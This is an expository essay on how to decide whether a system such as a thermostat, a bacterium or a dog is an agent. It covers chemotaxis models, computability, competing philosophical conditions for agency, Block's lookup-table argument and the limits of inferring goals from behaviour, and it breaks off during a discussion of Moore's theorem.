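# Deciding whether a system is an agent, and whether computable behaviour rules agency out

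## Agency, behaviour functions and computability

Agency is a system's capacity to act. Most authors take acting to mean steering outcomes toward a goal of the system's own, but they disagree about what else it requires. Philosophers and biologists mostly agree that people are agents, argue a little more about animals, and dispute whether bacteria, thermostats and computer programs are agents. Some of the dispute is about how such systems work, but two people who agree on every fact about a bacterium can still disagree on whether it acts.

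One example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in water with more sugar on one side than the other. The cell swims by rotating its flagella, six to eight rigid filaments spread over its surface. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, flagella that turn counterclockwise form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, they separate and the cell "tumbles", staying in about the same place but ending up pointing another way. Without a gradient, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

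*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* describes the cell's signalling system, which compares the present concentration of an attractant, here the sugar, with the past one. The cell runs if the concentration is rising and tumbles otherwise, though in practice the comparison only changes how likely it is to tumble. *Inferring the Chemotactic Strategy of P. putida and E. coli* reports that Berg and Brown made the first quantitative study of the movement in the early 1970s and found that the cell tumbles less often while it moves along a gradient. Runs toward the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell drifts toward the sugar, even though it cannot aim at it.

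A cell that ends up near sugar may have sought it or may just have arrived there. This case raises three questions. The first is whether some general rule, applied to a record of what the cell does after each stimulus, could show that it is an agent. The second is whether writing down the complete function from what the cell has encountered to what it does would show that it is not an agent, as one argument from computability holds. The third is whether the cell's status as an agent depends on the describer's choice of boundary, causal variables and standards, which some authors call a reference frame.

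### From a record of responses to a behaviour function

A stimulus-response pattern is a table of what a system does after each input. A crude thermostat's table has two rows: below 20 degrees the heating is on, and at 20 degrees or above it is off. The table is a function from the set of inputs, X, to the set of outputs, Y. The thermostat's output depends only on the current temperature, not on its past.

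Most real thermostats have a gap between two thresholds, which stops the boiler from switching every few seconds. For example, the heating comes on below 19 degrees, goes off above 21, and stays as it was in between. At 20 degrees it is sometimes on and sometimes off, so the output is not a function of the present temperature alone. The output yₙ is instead a function of the starting state s₀ and the temperatures so far, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.

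A system's behaviour function maps its starting state and history of inputs to its outputs. The only part of that history the thermostat needs to store is whether the heating was last on or off. An engineer could therefore write the same function as two short rules, one for the next state and one for the output. A system with more memory needs more states.

Chance calls for one more change. Two bacteria with the same past can do different things in the next second, so the behaviour function gives probabilities instead: for each starting state and history, how likely each output is. *Haloarchaea swim slowly for optimal chemotactic efficiency in low nutrient environments* contains a function of this kind, written for simulated archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria) by analogy with bacterial signalling. Let c(t′) be the concentration that the cell met at time t′, and λ₀ its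 ordinary rate of tumbling. Its rate at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ [1 − ∫ c(t′) R(t − t′) dt′],

where the integral runs over the whole past up to t. The weight on a concentration that the cell met a time τ ago is

R(τ) = W k e^(−kτ) [1 − kτ/2 − (kτ/2)²].

W sets how strongly the cell responds, and k sets how fast the influence of past concentrations fades. The weights are positive for the recent past (τ below about 1.24/k), negative for everything earlier, and add up to zero. In a constant concentration the integral is therefore zero, and the cell tumbles at its ordinary rate whatever that concentration is. If the concentration rises steadily by an amount a per second, the integral is 3aW/2k and the tumbling rate drops to λ₀(1 − 3aW/2k), provided the rise is slow enough to keep the rate positive. A fall at the same speed raises the rate by the same amount. Because the cell responds only to changes,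 it can climb a gradient at low or high concentrations. Real *E. coli* also work over a wide range; according to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis*, their sensing network discriminates concentrations over about five orders of magnitude.

How much history the behaviour function should include is an empirical question. Several earlier models assumed that the bacterium's memory resets at every tumble. Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri (2011) point out in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* that experiments do not support this assumption, so a function that includes only the history since the last tumble is wrong for this organism.

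A behaviour function also covers more than any record, because it includes histories that the cell might have met but didn't, some of which only an experimenter would produce. In the wild, the cell's own tumbles help determine which concentrations it meets next. The function leaves out this feedback and gives a response to any sequence of inputs, whatever produced it.

### Computable functions and the Church-Turing thesis

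A function is computable if a finite step-by-step procedure gives the right output for every input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a procedure has a finite number of exact instructions and produces a result after finitely many steps, and a person could carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity.

For example, a simple procedure can determine whether a string of 0s and 1s, of any length, contains an even or an odd number of 1s. It starts with the word "even" and reads the string from left to right, switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1 and keeping the same word at each 0. The final word is the answer. For 10110 the successive words are odd, odd, even, odd, odd, so the answer is odd. These instructions fit in a few lines, even though they cover infinitely many strings.

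In 1936, Alan Turing defined this sort of clerical work mathematically. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, a scanner that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its state and the symbol under the scanner together determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. (The odd-or-even procedure needs one state for each word and another for stopping.) The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever can be calculated by a step-by-step procedure. Nobody has proved it, and a proof is hard even to formulate because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion. But the evidence for it is strong. Logicians have tried to make the notion exact in many unrelated ways, and every attempt has picked out the same class of functions.

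Many functions cannot be computed by any Turing machine, because one can number all Turing-machine programs (first, second, third and so on), but there are vastly more functions on the whole numbers than there are whole numbers. A standard example is the halting function h, where h(n) is 1 if the nth Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. The value of h(n) is fixed for each n, but no Turing machine computes h.

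In *Strange (mental) machines*, a conference paper on life and computation, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands inferred from the Church-Turing thesis that every process in an organism that determines a consistent response should lie within the limits of Turing machines. But a consistent response need not be computable, as h shows. The thesis doesn't support the inference either, because it concerns what a person can calculate by rote. That a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy is a separate claim about physics, and it remains open according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the longer version of the paper, *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (2026), Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands present the inference only as something people sometimes argue, and they warn against treating the thesis as a boundary on cognition.

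Every function with finitely many inputs is computable, because a table can list each input with its output, and looking up the input in the table is a procedure for finding the output. A thermostat with three temperature bands and two states needs six rows. The function is computable even if nobody knows what the table contains. Suppose g has a single input, and its value is 1 if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and 0 if not. Mathematicians have not settled which value is correct, but g is computable because one of two very short procedures ("answer 1" or "answer 0") is right. The same argument helps defend Turing's analysis of human calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a finite list of tables captures what a clerk does, however elaborate the clerk's states of mind, as long as only finitely many of those states matter and the clerk takes in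 only a limited number of symbols at once.

If a bacterium registers one of two inputs each second, "rising" or "not rising", and lives for an hour, it can meet 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2³⁶⁰⁰ different histories from a given starting state. That number is more than a thousand digits long, but it is finite, so a table could in principle list the bacterium's response to every history. The same reasoning applies to a human being, given a bounded life and finitely many inputs that make a difference, so computability of this sort is an easy condition to meet.

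The table argument assumes that there are finitely many inputs and that every entry can be written out. If a concentration can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many inputs and the argument no longer applies, though the function may still be computable, or open to approximation, for other reasons. Probabilities can also be a problem because some real numbers are uncomputable, meaning that no procedure generates their digits one after another. Nobody could write out a table containing such a number. Rounding every entry to ten decimal places avoids this problem but makes the table approximate.

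### Modelling, computing and predicting: the Watt governor

If an organism's behaviour is computable, it does not follow that the organism is a computer or that an observer could predict its next move. The Watt governor, a mechanical speed regulator that James Watt adapted for his steam engine in 1788, helps distinguish these ideas. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage narrows the steam valve. This slows the engine, so the arms drop and the valve opens again.

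A computation can model all this. Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine. Then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where n is the gearing between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction at the hinges. With a second equation for the way the valve affects ω, a program can start from a given angle and speed, work out how both are changing, move the clock on by a thousandth of a second and repeat. When the arms are steady and away from the vertical, the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms 30 centimetres long on a spindle that makes 67 turns a minute settle at about 48 degrees, and at 76 turns a minute they settle at about 59.

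The philosopher Timothy van Gelder compared the governor with an imaginary algorithmic governor that measures the speed, checks it against a target, calculates a correction and then adjusts the valve. The real device has no such sequence of steps. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, who take up his example, expect most people to deny that the real device computes. More generally, they distinguish the claim that a system computes, which is about its own causal structure, from the claim that it can be modelled, which is about what people can formalise. They add that an algorithmic governor would do the job much worse.

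How firm the denial is depends on what counts as computing, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms up in the morning sun. If its successive temperatures are labelled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock goes through the same sequence as a circuit that keeps flipping a bit. On the most liberal account, which requires only such a labelling, the rock computes. A stricter account requires each state to cause the next, which excludes the rock because the sun causes its temperature changes. The governor is harder to exclude, since the position of its arms helps to cause what follows. Anderson and Piccinini tighten the conditions further, partly because the causal accounts still imply that every physical system performs some computation. A verdict that the governor or a bacterium computes therefore depends on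 a contested theory, while the equations are enough to support the claim that a computation can model it.

Whether a behaviour function is computable is a separate question from whether anyone can predict the behaviour in practice. An engine driver who knows no mathematics can predict that the speed will stay close to its usual value. Conversely, a function can have a simple procedure that nobody could finish. The truth-table test, which checks whether a formula of propositional logic is true in every possible case, needs 2ⁿ rows for n variables, which is more than a billion for thirty. A biologist might know the bacterium's behaviour function exactly and still not know when the next tumble will come. If runs last a second on average and their lengths are exponentially distributed, roughly one run in seven lasts more than two seconds, but the function does not specify which. Rodriguez-Vergara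 and Husbands reserve "non-computable" for unpredictability that no finite algorithm could remove even in principle, and distinguish it from cases where people merely lack information.

### Goals and the intentional stance

The governor holds an engine near one speed while the load and the steam pressure vary. This is goal-directed behaviour in the thin sense that it reaches or keeps a certain outcome across varied conditions. Some authors count such behaviour as agency and others do not. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands doubt that the governor has agency. In their view, people tend to confuse its behaviour with a computation because they ascribe goals to a process that presumably has none.

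The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals and choosing reasonably. A chess player who knows nothing about a program's code can still expect it to rescue its queen when the queen is attacked. Whether the success of such predictions shows that the system really has beliefs and goals is a separate question.

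People slip into the stance with systems of very different complexity. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature while storing at most one fact. A bacterium moves toward sugar by changing how often it tumbles. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled pond organism, can respond to repeated irritation in a series of steps, from bending away to contracting and finally letting go of the surface it sits on. The digger wasp drags its paralysed prey to its burrow and leaves it at the entrance while inspecting the inside. In the classic account, the wasp repeats the inspection every time an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres.

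## Choosing the system and the conditions for agency

To decide whether a system is an agent, we must first specify what the system includes. A thermostat could be just the sensor and switch on the wall, or it could also include the boiler, or even the heated room. Each boundary gives a different behaviour function. If the system is only the sensor and switch, the room temperature is an input. If it includes the room, that temperature is an internal state, and the inputs are the cold outside and the hand that turns the dial.

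In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) repeat an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. They argue that every condition for agency is relative to choices of this kind.

*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) proposes a thought experiment to narrow down which biological entities could have goals. An entity is a candidate if it could be moved to a random place in its normal environment and still maintain itself and reproduce. A bacterium passes because it can live almost anywhere in suitable water, but one of its flagella fails. A human gene fails because the cell copies it only as part of a longer stretch of DNA. Most organs fail too, because a surgeon would have to reconnect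 them. A honey bee colony passes, and beekeepers routinely move whole hives.

A system that passes the test is only a candidate agent. Bourrat and Barron leave open whether it really has goals, and they admit that the choice of "normal environment" is partly arbitrary. For example, some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves from one place in the genome to another, depend on proteins that other retrotransposons encode. They pass if the normal environment is taken to include those proteins, but not otherwise.

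### Individuality, activity and norms

Abel and colleagues and several other recent authors start from the definition in *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. *Defining Agency* first describes an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment, a description meant to be uncontroversial. It then draws from this description three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

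Individuality means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock hold together physically, but which of them count as parts of the clock depends on people's interest in telling the time. A living cell, by contrast, continually makes its own components, including the membrane that encloses them.

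Barandiaran and colleagues give a regress argument for this condition. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would be an agent too, and would need another observer to draw its own boundary, without end. The argument shows only that some agents must be individuals without an observer drawing their boundary, not that all must be. An engineer who is an individual in her own right could draw a boundary around a thermostat, and the regress would stop with her.

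Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it. One way to make this precise is to ask where the energy comes from: a cell that pumps ions across its membrane spends its own energy, while a cell that swells by osmosis does not. But a gliding bird steers with tiny wing movements while the wind supplies most of the energy, and gliding still looks like an action. Another way is to check statistically whether changes inside the system precede and predict changes outside. This test has trouble distinguishing diving off a cliff from falling off it, because the two are physically almost the same except for a split second.

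Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causation. An agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. In symbols,

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E),

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E),

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q.

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact, and p is the part of Q that the agent can alter during some interval T. Of the three equations, only the third treats agent and environment differently. Before a dive, the ground holds the diver up. A few muscle movements (a change in S) remove that support (a change in p), and gravity pulls the diver down. The same movements in the middle of a field would produce only a hop, so whether they amount to a dive also depends on conditions that the diver does not control.

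The third equation by itself also fits a thermostat, whose switch changes whether the boiler heats the room. Barandiaran and colleagues can still exclude the thermostat, because they require individuality before the other two conditions can apply.

Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions according to a standard of its own, by which it can succeed or fail. Planets do not meet this condition, because they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own muscles, but they serve no goal of hers, so they are not actions. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the most basic norms come from the precariousness of life. A cell disintegrates if its metabolism stops, so some conditions are good or bad for it whatever an observer thinks.

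One could object that precariousness alone doesn't create a norm. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting the wax that feeds it, and it goes out when this fails, but few people would say that it ought to stay alight. The flame lacks regulation, since it cannot switch to a different activity when the wax runs low. The account needs both dependence on continued activity and control over that activity.

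*Defining Agency* applies the conditions to five cases. A gas in a container fails all three. A cell undergoing passive osmosis fails on asymmetry, and so does a kitten being warmed by its mother, because the mother supplies the warmth, even though it meets the kitten's needs. The person with tremors fails on normativity. Only a bacterium whose movement along a chemical gradient depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise describes a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient as a widely accepted paradigm of agency. These verdicts apply to episodes, so the same kitten may be an agent a minute later, when it crawls toward its mother, and a bacterium is not acting as an agent while it drifts in a current.

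Abel and colleagues count four conditions because they separate having a goal from adapting to inputs, which the original three-part list combines under normativity. A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees illustrates the difference. It could be said to have that setting as its goal, but nothing it senses affects what it does. It could therefore meet the goal condition on the four-part list while failing the adaptation condition, whereas on the three-part list it fails normativity because it regulates nothing.

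### Eight criteria for a whole that causes its actions

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, start from a different worry, that when a dog runs after a ball, the dog as a whole may not be the cause. The environment, one part of the dog's brain, or the physics of its smallest constituents might have determined the movement instead. They offer eight criteria for a system to which none of these explanations applies.

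Three of the criteria mainly concern the environment. Thermodynamic autonomy requires a physical boundary and continual work to stay out of equilibrium with the surroundings, which excludes anything that outside forces pass straight through. Persistence excludes whatever does not last long enough to have effects. An organism lasts by keeping its organisation while replacing its atoms, unlike a rock, which lasts only because it is hard and inert. Endogenous activity excludes machines that only respond to stimuli. Potter and Mitchell cite central pattern generators, neural circuits that spontaneously produce the rhythms of walking, swimming and flying. They also cite brain-imaging work in which a task typically accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the background activity in the relevant areas.

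They explain endogenous activity partly by saying that an observer should not be able to predict the system's behaviour from external states alone. Taken literally, this criterion is easy to meet. Even a thermostat with two switching thresholds meets it, because its behaviour also depends on its stored state. The bacterium meets it in a stronger way, because it keeps running and tumbling when nothing around it changes.

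Holistic integration excludes systems in which one part determines what the whole does. In bacterial chemotaxis, a well-understood pathway leads from a receptor through a chain of chemical signals to the flagella, but the cell's metabolic state also influences this pathway, so the same stimulus can produce different behaviour. Potter and Mitchell think the pathway seems to determine the cell's behaviour on its own only because experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant.

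Low-level indeterminacy and multiple realisability are conditions on a system's physics. Low-level indeterminacy requires that the system's complete microscopic state does not fix everything it does next. Multiple realisability requires that its behaviour does not depend on its exact microscopic details. Suppose a neuron fires whenever it receives enough input within a short time. It would not have fired with too little input, but it would still have fired if the same amount had arrived in a slightly different pattern. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the amount of input, not its exact microscopic form, made the difference to whether the neuron fired.

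Multiple realisability and indeterminacy do little to separate agents from other things. Countless arrangements of molecules in a thermostat's sensor give the same reading, so the thermostat has multiple realisability too. Indeterminacy, if it exists, affects every physical system. Physicists disagree about whether it exists, since some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as David Bohm's, are deterministic. If agency requires indeterminacy, then whether a dog can act depends on an open question in physics.

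Historicity excludes systems that have no history of selection or learning to explain why signals affect them as they do. On this view, a food molecule means something good to a bacterium because moving toward such molecules helped its ancestors persist. Agent-level normativity excludes the view that beliefs, desires and intentions cause everything an animal does and the animal is merely where they occur. Potter and Mitchell reply that only a whole agent can have a belief. It is also the whole organism that survives and reproduces, or fails to, as a result of what it does.

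Each criterion is a matter of degree, and Potter and Mitchell expect different organisms to have different "agency profiles". In the 2026 *Quanta Magazine* essay on biological agency, *Is Life Just Different?*, Mitchell objects to using definitions as all-or-none tests, and Potter recommends developing ways to measure the separate dimensions. Treating the criteria as matters of degree avoids an arbitrary cut-off. But the 2022 paper also calls each criterion necessary, and without minimum values, a system is excluded only if it does not meet one of the criteria at all.

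### The thermostat, the bacterium and the dog

The table below applies both lists. Its first four rows come from Barandiaran and colleagues, with adaptation given its own row, as in Abel and colleagues' version. The other eight come from Potter and Mitchell. The entries for the bacterium mostly follow these authors, while those for the thermostat and the dog apply their definitions.

| Condition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Dog |
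|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No: makers and users decide what belongs to it | Yes: makes and repairs its own parts | Yes |
| Source of activity | Arguable: its switch changes how the room heats up | Yes when it swims, no when it drifts | Yes when it walks, no when someone carries it |
| Norms of its own | No: a cold room does not harm it | Yes, if needing food to survive supplies a norm | Yes, including learned ones |
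| Adaptation | Yes, in a simple form | Yes: tumbles less often as sugar rises | Yes, including learning |
| Thermodynamic autonomy | Very low: has a casing but does no work to maintain itself | High | High |
| Persistence | Passive, like a rock's | Active | Active |
| Endogenous activity | Very low: waits for a temperature change | Yes: runs and tumbles without a gradient | High |
| Holistic integration | Low: sensor and switch explain the behaviour | Substantial | High |
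| Low-level indeterminacy | Same as any physical system | Same | Same |
| Multiple realisability | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Historicity | Only its makers' history of design | Selection over many generations | Selection and individual learning |
| Agent-level normativity | No: success matters to the occupants | Yes, if surviving as a whole is enough | Yes |

People who call the thermostat an agent can argue that it adapts and perhaps that it is a source of activity. Those who disagree usually point to whose goal it has. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency* (2025), Fulda accepts that thermostats and guided missiles are purposive but denies that they are agents, because their goals come from their designers. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), Soto and Sonnenschein likewise attribute any apparent agency in a machine to the people who made it. Tomczyk observes in *I Act Therefore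 I Live?* that the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues do not mention life. A machine that built and repaired itself, and whose survival depended on what it did, might therefore meet them.

The disagreement about the bacterium is over what counts as a norm. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) summarises a range of concepts that the philosopher Samir Okasha has distinguished. The least demanding requires only an internal source of movement, the most demanding requires a prior mental intention, and those in between require some kind of norm. A swimming bacterium meets the least demanding concept, and it meets the intermediate ones if its own survival can supply a norm. Hardly anyone would say it has prior intentions.

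The dog does well on every row where the three systems differ. Someone who still denies that the dog acts must be relying on a condition in neither list, such as the ability to reflect consciously on one's options.

The two lists can also lead to different answers about the same system. Barandiaran and colleagues count even minimal protocells, which are very simple membrane-bound chemical systems, as agents if they maintain themselves and regulate their exchanges with the environment. A protocell that researchers have just assembled could meet those conditions, but it fails Potter and Mitchell's criterion of historicity because it has no ancestors and has not learned anything. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that norms depend on how a system is organised now, and Potter and Mitchell add that they also depend on how it came to be organised that way.

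### Does biology need the concept?

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (2025) that it does not. They criticised the view that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, are capable of goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither physical mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In their view, a bacterium's goal-directedness is simply adaptation. Earlier cells that moved toward food left more descendants, and the present cell inherits the machinery. Humans can set themselves goals unrelated to reproduction, but this takes a complex nervous system. On their account, once biologists have explained adaptation and human planning separately, there is no other kind of goal-directedness for a general concept of agency to explain.

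DiFrisco and Gawne add that explanations by agency are of no use to experimenters. Saying that a wound healed because the organism was pursuing the goal of healing does not let them predict when healing will fail. A goal inferred only from what an organism does cannot explain why the organism does it.

They also deny that anyone could test whether the whole organism, rather than its parts, caused something. An experimenter can change a receptor, the temperature or the cell's metabolism, but cannot change the whole while leaving the parts alone. This is a serious objection to how Potter and Mitchell use holistic integration. If metabolism influences chemotaxis, the receptor pathway is not the complete cause, but a biologist can add metabolism to the mechanism. Potter and Mitchell could reply that a mechanism that includes the entire cell is the cell acting as a whole. The two sides would then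 disagree more about what to call the process than about what happens in the cell.

In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that DiFrisco and Gawne confused a phenomenon with a theory. He treats agency as a real property that arises from molecular, developmental and evolutionary mechanisms, and had already compared it to immunity and metabolism in a 2023 survey for the John Templeton Foundation. Nobody rejects the concept of photosynthesis because chemists can describe the absorption of light and the splitting of water separately, or the melting of ice because physicists can describe the hydrogen bonds. Natural selection also leaves much unexplained. It explains why hares run from foxes but not why a particular hare turned left at a particular moment, which depends on the ground, the hare's fatigue, its past experience and a great deal of processing in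 its brain.

Ball concedes that some advocates of agency claim too much, and he calls the demand for evidence of goals beyond the behaviour itself a good point. He compares agency with photosynthesis and melting ice, but chemists have agreed ways to tell whether photosynthesis is taking place, and physicists can measure the heat that ice absorbs as it melts. The Quanta essay, although sympathetic to agency, acknowledges that no comparable theory of agency exists yet. Ball's reply makes a good case that agency could be real without being an extra force, but it answers the complaint about research less well.

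Fulda says more about what would count as evidence for a goal. Suppose a system does something in order to reach a goal in particular circumstances. If reaching that goal had required a different action, the system would have done that instead, and if it had had another goal, it would have done what that goal required. For example, if a fleeing gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left. A claim about a goal can therefore have testable consequences. For the bacterium, an experimenter can move the sugar to the other side of the dish and see whether the longer runs now point that way.

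This test does not distinguish the bacterium from a thermostat. If someone opens a window, the thermostat keeps the boiler on for longer, as the goal of a warm room requires. To explain why only the bacterium is an agent, Fulda needs a goal that belongs to the system itself. He argues for combining two existing accounts. One, which includes the work of Barandiaran and colleagues, identifies the physical organisation that makes agency possible. The other describes how agents adjust their means to their goals. According to Fulda, the first explains how agency can be part of the physical world but makes explanations by goals seem unnecessary, while the second shows why such explanations are needed but does not explain what physically realises them.

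Okasha told Quanta Magazine that agency very often seems "no more than a fancy synonym for phenotypic or behavioral plasticity". Plasticity is an organism's capacity to develop or behave differently in different conditions. If agency is only that, calling organisms agents just renames a capacity that biologists of every school already accept.

The doubt is justified if an account requires only flexible responses. But goal-directedness is more specific than plasticity, because the varied responses have to serve some outcome. A plant that grows shorter in poor soil is plastic even if its shortness achieves nothing. Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, also require self-maintenance. They define an agent as a system that regulates its own structure and activity and so contributes to its own persistence. Sultan told Quanta that this involves no conscious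 desire and that biologists can test for it.

A thermostat also varies its response to keep an outcome steady, so individuality and the system's own norms must be what distinguish agency from both plasticity and simple control. A table of stimuli and responses does not show whether the system builds its own boundary or what happens to the system when it fails. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore regard attributions of agency based on behaviour alone as much less secure than those based on a study of the system's internal organisation.

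## Looking for a general rule over stimulus-response patterns

Behaviour is usually easier to record than internal organisation, so a general rule that sorts stimulus-response patterns into agential and non-agential ones would be useful. Candidate rules are easy to produce. A system with three sensors, each on or off, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. If it has two possible responses, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables assigning a response to each input. A rule labels each table "agential" or "non-agential", so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible rules, a 78-digit number. Every one of them is computable because a list of 256 labels is finite.

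One of these rules labels every table agential. Another labels a table agential only if the first response appears in an odd number of rows. Neither is a serious candidate, but both are as computable as any better rule would be. The difficulty is justifying the choice of one rule over the others.

Stimulus-response tables alone are little help in deciding whether a system is an agent. Suppose a cell has sensors for food, poison and light, and keeps swimming if there is food and no poison, regardless of light. A security lamp has sensors for movement, daylight and rain, and comes on if there is movement and no daylight, regardless of rain. If we write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the two tables are identical, so any rule that uses only the tables must classify the cell and the lamp the same way. A rule that separates them has to use other facts, such as that the cell dies without food.

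Adding memory makes the tables longer but doesn't change the problem. If the response depends on the current reading and the previous one, there are 64 pairs of readings and 2⁶⁴ possible tables, about 18 quintillion, which a finite list could still sort.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a machine that works from a much larger table, which covers everything a person might say in an hour. English has finitely many words, so people can type only finitely many conversations in that time. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. It repeats this search each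 time the interrogator replies, so if the interrogator answers with C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C.

The machine always replies sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He extends the argument from typing to behaviour in general. If a person's senses rounded every stimulus to a fine enough scale, he argues, the person's behaviour would not change, so there are finitely many possible sequences of stimuli in a limited time. Programmers could in principle list a response to each and build a robot that acts like a person in every situation.

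Block was writing about intelligence. To apply his argument to agency, we need the premise that a system does not act if other people chose and stored all its responses beforehand. If that is right, a person and a robot with responses stored this way could have the same behaviour function over some period although only the person is an agent, so no rule over behaviour functions could classify both correctly. Someone who thinks the robot does act, because it responds suitably to everything, can reject the premise and keep looking for a rule.

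The obvious objection is that the list would be impossibly long. Block quotes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of a hundred sentences then has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His reply is sound, but it limits what the example shows. A biologist will never meet an animal that works from a list of this size, so suitable behaviour over long and varied tests is still good evidence that the animal isn't using one. A behavioural rule could therefore be reliable in practice even if it is wrong as a definition.

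One could also amend the definition to require that the system produce its sensible responses without an exponentially growing search. Block points out that this is a condition on internal processing, so the amended definition no longer relies on behaviour alone.

A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a behavioural rule could exclude the machine, but someone would have to identify the difference in behaviour. The time limit is a candidate, since the machine has no replies left once its hour is over. Block answers that programmers could prepare a list for a test of any given length, and that people have limits too, since no human being could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

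Block objects to the lookup machine because a programmer thought of each particular reply. If engineers instead gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he would count the intelligence as the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents who fostered it. Block's objection is narrower than that of Fulda, who denies that thermostats are agents because their goals come from their designers.

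In a later chapter, Block adds that ordinary descriptions of behaviour already contain assumptions about the mind. Motions that count as throwing if they have one mental cause might be a dance to get ants off if they have another. An observer who records "throws" as the response has therefore already judged the cause, so a rule that relies on that record does not use behaviour alone.

### The zero-reward result

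Perhaps a rule could pick out the tables that serve a goal. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a reward function from a system's behaviour. The function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and so represents what the system is trying to achieve. Abel and colleagues note that a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, a result they trace to papers from 1998 and 2000 by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng.

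A way of behaving is optimal if no other way earns a greater total reward. If every reward is zero, every total is zero, so every way of behaving is optimal.

Forbidding the zero function would not be enough, because other rewards also fit too easily. For each of the 256 tables, we can construct a reward that is 1 whenever the system gives the response listed in the table and 0 otherwise. That table is then the single best way to earn the reward. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could even credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A rule that counts a system as an agent whenever some goal fits its behaviour perfectly will therefore count everything as an agent.

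Despite this result, some goals can fit a system's behaviour better than others once we make further assumptions. One popular approach uses the principle of maximum entropy. In a simple version, a system with two actions takes each with a probability proportional to e raised to that action's reward. If both rewards are zero, the system should choose each action half the time. If moving toward sugar earns 2 and moving away earns 0, it should move toward sugar about 88 percent of the time. A cell that does so in 88 trials out of 100 fits the second set of rewards much better than the first.

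Inferring the goal depends heavily on the extra assumption that systems tend to take the action with the higher reward. A cell whose goal was to avoid sugar, but which usually took the worse action, would leave the same record. A preference for simple explanations does not necessarily help. Abel and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann whose title states that Occam's razor is insufficient for inferring the preferences of irrational agents. A rule about goals therefore has to include an assumption about how competently the system pursues them, and behaviour alone does not provide that assumption.

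### Moore's theorem

So far we have assumed that the investigator knows the whole behaviour function. If the three-sensor system has no memory, eight observations are enough to fill in its table. If it has memory, no number of observations is enough unless the investigator knows something else about the system.

In 1956, Edward Moore proved a theorem about machines with finitely many internal states. For any finite experiment on such a machine, some other machine would have produced the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment. This holds even if the investigator can use several copies of the machine that all start in the same state.

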